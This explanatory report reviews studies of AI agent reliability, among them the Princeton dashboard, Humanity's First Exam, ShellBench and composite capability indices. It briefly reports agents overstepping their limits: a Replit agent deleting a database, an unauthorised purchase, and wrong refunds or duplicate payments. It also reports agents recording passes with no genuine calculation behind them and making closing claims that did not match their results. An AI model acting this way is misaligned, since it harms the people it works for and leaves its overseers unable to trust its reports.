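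Costs were hard to predict too. GPT-5.5's resource score of 0.61 on GAIA means that the standard deviation of quantities such as cost and time was about half the mean. On the airline tasks, it was about a sixth of the mean.

### Robustness

Rewording the instructions hurt many models more than faulty tools did. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate fell from 46.7% to about 32% when the questions were reworded in casual language, which gives it a prompt robustness of 0.69. Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate fell from 79.2% to about 70%. Several models that handled rewording well on the airline tasks handled it much worse on GAIA. The researchers suggest that the airline system allows only a few valid actions, which limits the effect of a misreading, while on the open web a slight misreading can lead to an entirely different search.

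A rewording is a fair test only if it keeps the meaning, and GPT-4o's rewordings don't always keep it. One question in the paper asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording asks directly about Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. Added hints like this make agents look more reliable than they are. In an airline example, from a stronger setting that the main results don't use, "3 checked bags" becomes "a few bags with me---three total", which no longer says that the bags are checked. Lost details make agents look less reliable than they are. The automatic filter removed leftover formatting and very short texts, so it wouldn't have caught either change.

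Most models scored close to 1 with faulty tools, but the test was milder than a fault rate of 20% suggests. In the paper's pseudocode, the fault injector retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail in 10.5% of cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so an error reaches the agent on only about 2% of calls. An agent that makes 20 calls would see no errors in about two-thirds of its runs. The harsher faults in *Claw-Eval* sharply reduced pass^3. Rabanser and colleagues say their faults and format changes cover only some of the problems agents meet in practice.

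The airline scores for robustness also come from very few runs. GPT-5.5's environment score of 0.92 corresponds to 19 successes in 26 runs, whereas its normal success rate would have produced about 21. With 26 runs, a success rate near 80% has a standard error of about 8 points, so a difference of two successes could easily be luck.

### Confidence

To measure calibration, the team sorts answers into ten bands of stated confidence. If an agent states 90% confidence but succeeds 55% of the time, that band has a gap of 35 points. The calibration error is the average gap across bands, weighted by the number of answers in each.

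An agent can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. If it succeeds on 70% of tasks and claims 70% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is scored with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. This agent scores 0.5, the same as guessing. An agent whose percentages are all too high can still be useful if its right answers tend to get higher confidence than its wrong ones, because a company can accept the most confident half and have a person check the rest.

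Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models, while discrimination had improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA. Between versions 2.5 and 3.5 of Google's Flash models, for example, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79, while AUROC, which measures discrimination, fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model's average confidence is closer to its average success rate, but its confidence in each answer barely distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones.

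Some of the improvement in calibration comes from higher accuracy. If an agent always claims 100% confidence, its calibration and Brier scores both equal its accuracy. The Gemini models come close to this pattern on the airline tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an accuracy of 59.0% and scored 0.60 on both measures, while Gemini 3.5 Flash had an accuracy of 80.8% and scored 0.81 and 0.82. Their AUROC scores of 0.53 and 0.52 are also consistent with near-constant confidence. The newer model could have made all of these gains by being right more often, without lowering its stated confidence. GPT-5.5 doesn't fit this pattern, since its calibration score of 0.88 on GAIA is far above its accuracy of 62.8%.

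If an agent reported its average success rate, *a*, as its confidence on every task, its Brier score would be 1 − *a*(1 − *a*). Every Gemini model in the table scores below this baseline on both benchmarks. On GAIA, for example, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.80, while always reporting 79.2% would have scored 0.84. A company that had tested these models could predict their success better from their average success rates than from their stated confidence. GPT-5.5 beats the baseline on both benchmarks, though only by about 0.01 on the airline tasks.

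A reviewer of an earlier version on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, objected to asking agents how confident they are, because self-reported confidence is known to be poorly calibrated and can change with the wording of the question. Rabanser and colleagues reply in the paper that most users have no better option, because companies don't expose the models' internal probabilities, and a separate judge or a trained predictor adds cost. Their results therefore describe the warnings an ordinary customer can get, and a better method might extract more.

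### Safety

Newer models broke fewer rules. On the airline tasks, the share of runs without a violation rose from 86% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 97% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the 15 models. On GAIA, where agents mostly look things up, violations were rare.

Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but the dashboard doesn't support this very well. GPT-5.5's compliance score of 0.936 corresponds to violations in five of 78 runs, and its harm score of 0.40 means their average severity was 0.60, between medium and high. Nine of the 15 models average a harm score below 0.5 across both benchmarks, so their typical violation is above medium severity. Each model has so few violations that a single serious one can change its harm score a lot. The scores also depend on GPT-4o's judgements of severity. The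 researchers list this as a limitation and have yet to validate those judgements against human ones.

Rabanser and colleagues revisit three public failures: a Replit coding agent that deleted a company's database, an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without permission, and a New York City chatbot that gave illegal business advice. They argue that tests like theirs could have exposed each weakness before release. This is plausible for the chatbot, because testers could ask it the same legal question many times. It is much less certain for a rare catastrophe like the deleted database. Even 130 independent runs without a deletion would be consistent with a deletion rate of about 2%.

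### Two benchmarks and one harness for each

GPT-5.5's consistency score, which combines outcomes, actions and resources, is 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA. In overall reliability, the model ranks second of 15 on the airline tasks and eighth on GAIA. A third benchmark could easily change the order again. Neither of these two covers medicine, law or financial analysis, where failures would matter most.

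The harness could matter as much, as it did for GPT-5.4 in Nadgir and colleagues' test. The Princeton team used one harness per benchmark and plans to add commercial ones such as Claude Code and Codex. While checking the GAIA harness, the team found that a missing software component had made the agent fail every task with an Excel file. Such a fault lowers accuracy but raises outcome consistency, because an agent that can't open a file fails every time. The team also blocked several ways for the agent to get the benchmark's answers.

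Given these limits, the researchers recommend benchmarks that generate new variations of a task, such as by renaming fields or injecting faults. Testers should rerun these benchmarks at intervals to catch gradual decline. The researchers also want developers to train for consistency and discrimination, the areas with the least progress. They argue that companies should set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to live use, and that these minimums should be higher when people check less of the agent's work. They also warn that developers could game such scores, and that a high score should be necessary but not sufficient for deployment.

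Setting a sensible minimum would require knowing what the scores mean for a particular job, which the study doesn't establish. The default weights are the same for all three dimensions. The PREreview reviewer asks for guidance on weighting the measures, since a bank would care far more about harm than about steady running costs.

### How closely the overall score follows accuracy

The headline comparison between accuracy and reliability partly reflects a difference in their scales. The least accurate model on the dashboard has an average accuracy of 16.7% but already has an overall reliability of 0.69, which leaves little room for improvement. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash, average accuracy rose from 52.8% to 80.0% and overall reliability rose from 0.73 to 0.85. The 0.12 gain in reliability closed nearly half the gap to a perfect score, though it looks small next to the 27-point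 gain in accuracy.

A high overall reliability score doesn't mean that an agent is useful, either. One model with 25.7% accuracy on GAIA scores 0.82, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has 76.2% accuracy. The researchers intentionally measure reliability separately from accuracy.

Across all 15 models, though, overall reliability is strongly correlated with accuracy (0.92 on the dashboard). The correlation is 0.93 for predictability, 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness. Predictability accounts for about three-quarters of the rise in the overall score as accuracy rises, and much of that is because an overconfident agent's Brier score automatically improves when its accuracy does. The evidence that reliability is separate from accuracy is therefore stronger for consistency and robustness than for the overall score.

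### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

These correlations bear on the main objection to the project, which is that reliability will follow if developers simply pursue accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues discuss this objection in an appendix, where they note that a model that is always right can also be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. They compare the argument to the point in fairness research that a classifier with no errors is automatically fair, because no group can have a higher error rate than another.

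They reply that when two models have the same accuracy below 100%, one can still be steady and the other erratic. A model can also do well on the exact wording of a benchmark and badly on a slight variation, and a standard accuracy score can't show this. They also expect current models to remain far from perfect on realistic tests, because researchers keep writing harder ones.

The dashboard supports the first two points. Three models have an average accuracy between 49.9% and 52.8%. Their outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.73, and their prompt robustness from 0.76 to 0.96. The model with the lowest outcome consistency has the highest prompt robustness, so each measure would give a buyer choosing among the three important information that accuracy doesn't.

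Accuracy therefore does not determine reliability, but the two could still rise together closely enough for developers to concentrate on accuracy. The data roughly support this for predictability. For consistency, GPT-5.5 on GAIA is a counterexample, since it is ten points more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro but has lower outcome consistency (0.60 against 0.73). This comparison is not clear-cut, because the outcome consistency formula penalizes success rates near 50% on individual tasks, and a model may pass through that range on its way to solving them.

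The argument that benchmarks keep getting harder is the least convincing part of the reply. It explains why frontier models will keep failing frontier tests, but tasks like applying an airline's refund rules don't get harder every year. A model could in principle become accurate enough on a company's fixed set of routine tasks that separate measures of reliability would add nothing.

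## What happens when easy and everyday tasks are repeated

If greater accuracy alone can make a model dependable, it should do so first on easy or routine tasks. Two studies from November 2026 tested models repeatedly on such tasks. One used short questions that most people can answer at a glance, and the other used personal-assistant errands, such as choosing a restaurant for a group.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

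*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions about text and pictures. In one question, models must count the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a photograph. In another, they must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam's name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind.

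The questions form 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). To pass a family, a model has to answer each of the four questions correctly four times, or 16 correct answers in all. Kelly and colleagues call this measure family pass^4.

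The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the GPT-6 Astra used in the business tests, came first with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on family pass^4. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on family pass^4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. Yet the top five models solved every family at least once, and even the weakest model solved more than 98% of them at least once.

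The models answered each question six times, and the score estimates how often four answers would all be right. Six answers can be grouped into 15 different sets of four. If one answer is wrong, 5 of those sets contain no errors, so Yao and colleagues' unbiased formula gives an estimate of one third for that question. Multiplying the estimates for the four questions gives the family's score. The table compares this method with the simpler one of raising the observed success rate to the fourth power.

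| Wrong answers among a family's 24 | Score with the unbiased formula | Score with the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| One | 33% | 48% |
| Two, on different questions | 11% | 23% |
| Two, on the same question | 7% | 20% |

Kelly and colleagues based their measure on Yao and colleagues' work, so the unbiased column is probably the relevant one. In either column, a family loses at least half its credit for a single error in 24 answers.

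Family pass^4 penalizes errors so heavily that Astra's score shows roughly where its errors lie. A success rate of 97.8% means about 72 wrong answers out of 3,264. If Astra were equally likely to err on every question, its family pass^4 would be about 70% (0.978^16). It actually scored 92.4%, losing only about ten families' worth of credit. Since one error removes two-thirds of a family's credit, all 72 errors must fall within 11 to 15 families, an average of five to seven each. (With the simpler method, the upper limit is about 20 families.) Astra answered the questions in the remaining 120 or so families correctly every time.

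On easy questions, Astra is therefore closer to the steady model in the opening example than to the erratic one. This helps users who can find out which questions to avoid.

These totals can't show whether Astra's answers vary within a bad family. Six errors could mean that it always fails one variant and always passes the other three, or that it sometimes fails each of the four. The same ambiguity affects what Kelly and colleagues call the Family Reliability Gap, the share of families a model solves at least once minus its family pass^4. The gap ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 points across the 18 models, and the researchers present it as the difference between what models can do and what they do consistently. But Faisal's description implies that one right answer anywhere in a family counts as solving it. If so, a model that always fails the same variant and passes the others adds to the gap, even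 though its results on each variant never change.

### Pictures, effort and human error

Most wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 79 of the question families include pictures and 57 use only text. Questions with pictures therefore make up 58% of the exam, but visual errors account for 73% of the wrong answers. This means models were at least about twice as likely to answer a question incorrectly if it included a picture. They misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in another 23%.

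Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. One plausible explanation is that a model that has misread a picture will keep reasoning from the same misreading, however long it spends. Raising the effort setting to make a model more dependable is therefore likely to help less on work with photographs or diagrams.

The models could not search the web or run code. This keeps the harness from affecting the results, but the exam may therefore understate how well models handle text in everyday products. A model that can run code, for instance, can count the letters in a word with a short program.

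People make mistakes on these questions too. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below Astra's 97.8%, even though the researchers kept only seed questions that at least three of four raters had answered correctly. A person with a 9.2% chance of error on every question would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. Real people's errors probably cluster as Astra's do, so 21% is not an estimate of human reliability. Even so, comparing Astra's 92.4% with an assumed human score of 100% would be misleading.

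The exam is also small for such a strict measure, and Astra's score has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Kelly and colleagues resample whole families of questions to calculate their confidence intervals, which accounts for the links between related questions. Results for individual skills are much less certain because some categories contain only a few families, such as causal reasoning, which has two.

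### Whether models are getting steadier on easy questions

According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, frontier models made significant progress on the exam in the six months before its launch. This seems to conflict with Rabanser and colleagues, who found small and uneven gains in reliability over 24 months. But Google's announcement gives no earlier scores, so it's hard to say how large the progress was.

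The choice of questions probably exaggerates it. In May and June 2026, the researchers tested candidate seed questions on five models and kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted failures to be surprising, so reviewers checked each question for "shock value". The exam therefore concentrates on the weak spots of models from that spring. A later model with different weak spots would score better on it even if it made just as many mistakes on easy questions in general. The effect should be smaller for the variants, because the rule that a model had to fail applied only to the seeds.

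Two of the five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If a company's successive models share weaknesses, the exam may be slightly harder for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's, which took the top two places on single attempts.

For the same reason, the scores don't show how often models fail on the easy questions that people actually ask. The researchers drew their ideas for categories partly from popular social media posts about embarrassing AI mistakes, and then discarded questions that the test models always got right. Failure rates on ordinary easy questions should be lower. (The researchers keep 432 of the 544 questions private, which at least makes it harder for developers to train models on the answers.)

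Some real progress is still plausible, and it would not contradict the Princeton results. On questions this easy, developers can improve reliability a great deal just by improving accuracy. If Astra's errors were spread evenly, one more point of accuracy on single attempts would add about 12 points to its family pass^4. Models still fail often on harder jobs with many steps and files.

### Errands in messy folders

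*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks. Each model attempted each task three times at each of three effort levels in each of five harnesses, except that one model did not run in one harness. This left 59 model-harness pairs and 53,100 runs.

The tasks are based on nearly 10.5 million requests from people who agreed to share their use of AI assistants. The researchers used software to group similar requests and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to write a typical scenario for each large group. Developers then turned scenarios into tasks, each with a folder of emails, calendars, receipts and other records. The typical folder has 188 files, and some contain outdated information or phishing emails.

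The tasks are realistic, but the scores don't estimate what share of real requests a model would handle correctly. Every task counts equally, however common that kind of request is. An automated review also considered each task's difficulty, using sample runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so very easy errands are probably missing.

GPT-6 Astra came first, with a pass@1 of 62.5%. It succeeded at least once in three attempts 75.1% of the time and on all three attempts 48.8% of the time. The table compares these results with those of two hypothetical models that have the same pass@1, and with the average across all 59 combinations.

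| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 | Mixed results in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% | 26.3% |
| Same success rate on every task | 62.5% | 94.7% | 24.4% | 70.3% |
| Always passes or always fails each task | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Average of all combinations | 44.4% | 61.2% | 28.2% | 33.0% |

Astra's pass^3, the rate at which it succeeds on all three attempts at a task, is twice what it would be if every task were equally hard for it. But about a quarter of the time, three attempts at the same task with the same harness and effort level included both successes and failures.

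The three scores are enough to calculate how much of the variation comes from the tasks and settings and how much from chance differences between runs. The probability that two attempts both succeed is

pass^2 = pass@1 − (pass@3 − pass^3)/3

Astra has a 53.7% chance of succeeding in two runs of the same task in the same setting. If the two results were independent, the chance would be 39.1% (0.625²). The difference, 0.147, is the variance between tasks and settings. The total variance of a single pass-or-fail result is 0.625 × 0.375, or 0.234. So about 63% of the variance lies between tasks and settings, and 37% between runs. Sediqin and colleagues use the same kind of ratio in their study of professional tasks, treating the first part as signal and the second as noise.

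Nearly all of the 63% comes from differences between tasks, or from tasks that suit one harness or effort level better than another. Astra's average score ranged from 55.4% to 65.3% across harnesses, but differences of that size account for less than one percentage point of the total variance.

The result of one attempt helps predict the result of the next, which may be the most practical finding for users. After Astra succeeds at a task, a second attempt under the same conditions succeeds 86% of the time, compared with 23% after a failure. Across all the combinations, the figures are about 75% and 20%. Trying again after a failure therefore usually doesn't help, while one success makes another likely but doesn't guarantee it.

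A retry also helps only if the user notices that the first attempt failed, and someone who asks an assistant to reconcile a set of receipts may have to redo the work to check it. That user can't count on getting Astra's pass@3 rate of 75.1%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 61.4% at an estimated $0.19 per run, compared with $1.10 for Astra, so a user could buy five runs of Sol for the price of one run of Astra, but the extra runs are of limited use without a way to pick the right answer.

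A benchmark's overall score can stay nearly the same between runs while results on individual tasks change, because good and bad luck on different tasks largely cancel out. Koc and colleagues describe the variation between runs as small, since a combination's overall score typically had a standard deviation of only 2.0 points across the three attempts. Yet in the average combination, a third of the tasks gave mixed results. A company that reran the whole benchmark and got nearly the same total could easily miss this. Overall scores can also vary more than they did here. Sediqin and colleagues cite an analysis of 60,000 coding runs in which the score varied by up to 6 points depending on which run the testers used.

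### How much the harness matters

The five harnesses scored between 42.9% and 45.2% when averaged over models, while the models' averages ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%. Koc and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters much more than the harness. They attribute 95.7% of the variation between combinations to the model, 0.4% to the harness, and 4.0% to particular pairings and sampling noise.

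These percentages depend heavily on which models are tested. Including both very strong and very weak models makes the choice of model look dominant, but few buyers are choosing between the best and the worst. Among the five highest-scoring models, the model's share falls to 65.6% and the harness's share rises to 16.5%. Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in a harness called Pi but trails it by 7.6 points in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Averaged over the harnesses, the top three models are within 1.1 points of each other, so a buyer choosing among them has reason to look closely at the harness.

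This effect is still smaller than the 44-point gap between harnesses that Nadgir and colleagues found for GPT-5.4. One likely reason is that ShellBench compares widely used products with their default tools, while the lower of GPT-5.4's two scores came from a research harness. Several of the ShellBench researchers maintain OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses, so they have an interest in the comparison. OpenClaw came first, but it led Pi by only a hundredth of a point.

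The effect of reasoning effort also varied by model. The three leading models gained only 2.9 to 4.2 points between their lowest and highest settings, whereas Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 19.1 points, from 29.8% to 48.9%. Gemini 4 Carbon lost 4.1 points. Sonnet's overall score of 37.9% is therefore a poor guide for someone who plans to run it only at high effort.

### What ShellBench counts as a failure

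Most tasks have between five and 13 criteria, and a run passes only if it meets them all. If a task had eight criteria and a model met each one 94% of the time independently, it would pass only 61% of runs. This rule suits work where one mistake ruins the result, but it treats a small omission the same as a disastrous error.

One task asks the assistant to choose a restaurant that every member of a dinner party can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but according to an email it has a private booking that evening. Another has a table only at its more distant branch. The models chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Another 331 failed only because the models didn't name the files that determined the answer.

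The request did ask for those file names, so the models failed to follow an instruction. Most people who just want dinner would accept the answer anyway, though an accountant might have good reason to reject work with the same omission. Criteria about naming sources appear in 77 of the 100 tasks. When Koc and colleagues removed the criteria about sources and outdated information, OpenAI's Codex moved from fourth place to first in the ranking of harnesses.

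The dinner task also shows that a harness can make a model consistently better or worse at one thing. In Codex, GPT-6.1 Sol failed only at naming sources in eight of nine attempts, but this happened in just one of nine attempts in OpenClaw. A user who saw only the Codex results might conclude that Sol can't reliably follow the instruction to name sources.

### Errors by the judge

GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the tasks, and automatic tests graded the other ten. GPT-6.1 Sol was also one of the models under test and had helped write the scenarios. To check its grading, people graded a sample of individual criteria without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with it on 89.9% of the 278 decisions that had a clear human answer, confirming 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails.

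One in five of the judge's fail verdicts was therefore wrong by human judgment, and one wrong fail is enough to fail a whole run. Only about 6% of its pass verdicts were wrong, but a run needs several passes to succeed. If errors were independent, about 40% of passing runs with eight criteria would include at least one criterion that people would have failed. The true share is probably lower, since errors are likely to cluster in a few ambiguous criteria. Koc and colleagues didn't collect independent human verdicts on whole runs, which would have shown how often the judge's overall result was wrong.

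For repeated runs, an inconsistent judge is a bigger problem than a strict but consistent one. The researchers had the judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, and six received both a pass and a fail. Some of the mixed results in ShellBench must therefore come from the judge grading equally good work differently. This makes the agents look less consistent than they are and accounts for part of the 37% of Astra's variance that lies between runs.

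### Correct work that breaks a safety rule

ShellBench also checks whether agents avoid harmful steps, such as revealing private information in a reply. Of the 26,151 runs that met every criterion for correctness, 2,589 (9.9%) failed at least one safety criterion. Without the safety criteria, the average pass rate would have been 49.2% instead of 44.4%.

Some of these failures would be serious. In a task about freight bills, 40.3% of submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. Other failures are closer to incomplete answers. For example, 79.5% of submissions failed a safety criterion that requires a plan to make sure someone collects a child from school, but a submission can fail it just by not mentioning the child. Koc and colleagues interpret failures on six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in the tasks they plan to release as closer to incomplete answers. The 9.9% therefore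 mixes dangerous actions with omissions, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no principled way to measure the harm.

A model's overall pass rate did not fully predict its safety. Gemini 4 Carbon had the fourth-highest pass rate but failed a safety criterion in 20.6% of runs, more than twice as often as Astra (9.4%). The choice of harness made little difference.

### Confidence when nearly everything succeeds

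A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score too high for it to separate them. Nadgir and colleagues argue that researchers should keep saturated benchmarks, because they can still show differences in cost, consistency and confidence. Their 39 tasks on reproducing scientific results come from CORE-Bench, where the best agent scored 100% and the next four tied at 97.4%. With so few tasks, even the perfect score has a 95% confidence interval that extends down to 91%.

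When the researchers repeated the tasks with five OpenAI models, the agents succeeded on 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%. The Gemini models in the Princeton study, by contrast, were overconfident. A company that sent every result with less than 50% confidence to a human reviewer would have people checking many correct results.

The confidence scores did not help in deciding which results to check, either, because none of the five agents did better than random guessing at separating its successes from its failures. An agent's confidence tracked the number of error messages it had seen on the command line, but that number was unrelated to whether it eventually succeeded. An agent may hit many errors while installing old software and still reproduce the result correctly.

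The finding about discrimination is less certain than the one about calibration. Five agents with five runs each on 39 tasks make 975 runs, of which only about 70 failed. That is an average of 14 failures per agent, some of them repeated failures on the same task. In a sample that small, a moderately useful confidence score could easily look random. The 61-point gap between confidence and success is far too large to be due to chance, but the researchers asked for confidence only at the end of each run, and asking in a different way might reduce the gap.

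High accuracy also makes consistency harder to study. A model that succeeds on 97% of runs has little room to be inconsistent, so most of the difference between it and a slightly less accurate model comes from a few tasks. When Nadgir and colleagues allowed GPT-5.4 one, three, six and then nine helper agents, it scored 94.9%, 97.4%, 92.3% and 97.4% respectively, a range of two tasks out of 39. A saturated benchmark can show that models are dependable on its tasks, but ranking them by dependability requires many more tasks or runs.

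### Whether a recorded pass can be trusted

Repeated success is reassuring only if each success is genuine. Sediqin and colleagues checked this on their 108 professional tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. For each recorded pass, they reran the benchmark's grader on the saved work and looked for evidence that the agent had actually calculated its answer. They also compared the agent's closing claims with the result and checked whether the score stayed in the same band when the agent repeated the task.

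Only 19 of the 84 recorded passes (22.6%) cleared all four checks. Some of the saved work scored zero when the benchmark's own grader scored it a second time. Every model had some passes with no traceable calculation behind the answer, though the rate varied tenfold between models. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, 42.2% of 180 recorded passes cleared the checks, and instability was the main reason for failure.

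These percentages may leave out some legitimate passes. A pass counts as untrusted if the grader can't run again offline, even when nothing is wrong with the work, and a single failure in five runs is enough to fail the stability check. The percentages may also include passes that shouldn't count, because an agent can invent a number and print it with a short program, which will usually pass the check for genuine calculation.

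## Whether a high score on one kind of task predicts another

People often choose a model for work that no benchmark covers. Even a genuine, repeatable pass on one kind of task helps them only if success carries over to other kinds. They usually rely on a composite index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. An index is a good guide only if models that are better at one kind of task tend to be better at all of them, rather than each having its own strengths.

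### How an index combines benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. A simple average wouldn't work, because few models have taken all the same tests, and a score of 60% means more on a hard test than on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. It assigns each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and links them with an S-shaped logistic curve:

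expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores climb from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of capability. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude Opus 4 has 2.26, and GPT-5 at high effort has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, their expected scores would be 17%, 74% and 93%.

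A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. If one model has scores on benchmarks A and B and another has scores on B and C, their results on B put all three benchmarks on the same scale.

Summarizing a model's performance in one number can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose a coding benchmark and an image-reading benchmark both have a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4. One model scores 80% on coding and 40% on images, and another scores the reverse. The best fit for each model is a capability of 2.1, which predicts 60% on both benchmarks. Although the models have the same capability index value, a company that needs images read would get twice as many correct results from the second one.

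Ho and colleagues found that real models can do better or worse on a particular benchmark than their index values predict. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs in software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics.

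An index value also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding new information.

Despite these problems, the index predicts METR's time horizons better than most single benchmarks do. It accounted for 85% of the variation in them (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data.

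### How much one factor explains

An index can work this well because models that score high on one benchmark tend to score high on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means the models rank in the same order on both and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same subject area and 0.68 for pairs in different areas. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

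Researchers measure this shared movement with the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 configurations (each a model at one effort setting) on 12 benchmarks from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a closely related method and found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks from the same leaderboard. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90%, but with only 19 models and five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found about half on a broader set of benchmarks, all from 2023 or later. The methods differ, so the figures aren't strictly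 comparable, but one component seems to account for less of the variation when the tests are more varied.

The unexplained variation matters more than these percentages suggest. If models' scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points, predictions from a component that explains 79.4% of the variation would still typically be off by about 7 points (15 × √0.206), which is often more than the gap between neighboring models on a leaderboard.

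Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid work. One of them, GDPval, compares models' work with that of professionals. Zhu also predicted the scores on each of these four from the other 11 benchmarks. A model's average on the others accounted for 77% of the variation, compared with 46% for release date and model scale alone. Using three factors instead of one average raised the figure to 81%, but the gain disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees.

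Zhu trained these predictors on four-fifths of the configurations, including their scores on the target benchmark, and then used them to predict the scores of the remaining fifth. A company buying a model for a new kind of task usually has no scores from other models on that task to train a predictor on.

Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. According to Zhu, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight in the results of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Zhu retained only one, using a rule that keeps a factor only if it is larger than random data would usually produce. With 96 configurations, a second factor would have to account for about 13% of the variation to qualify. Zhu's second component accounted for about 8%, which could be noise or a real ability too small for the rule to detect. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts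 partly to sets of tests that don't cover all the relevant abilities, and adds that AI systems may need a different range of tests from people.

### Comparing old models with new ones

Much of the correlation between benchmarks comes from putting old and new models in the same analysis. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor. When Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample was too small to measure this drop precisely, and its 95% interval includes zero.

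Model size accounts for some of the correlation between scores on different tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) examined 4,395 models on 19 short reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, but it fell to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. He argues that what earlier studies called general ability was partly model size.

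A buyer comparing current models should expect scores on different benchmarks to correlate less than they do across a wider range of models, because current models are closer in general ability. Suppose general ability accounts for 80% of the variance in scores on each of two benchmarks and the rest is specific to each benchmark, so that the scores correlate at 0.8. If the standard deviation of general ability is half as large among models released in the same month, the variance from general ability falls by three-quarters, from 0.8 to 0.2. The benchmark-specific variance stays at 0.2, so general ability accounts for only half of the total and the correlation drops to 0.5.

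Krakauer suggests that models have also become more specialized. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variation in scores fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. But the later group has only four models, so the first component has to account for at least a third of the variation. Older tests also separate recent models poorly, because most of these models score near the top. Krakauer treats the results as provisional, and the evidence is too limited to establish a trend.

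### Why scores rise together

Whether an index can predict performance on a new kind of task depends on why the scores move together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent one, a high index value wouldn't help much to predict performance on a task that no developer had worked on.

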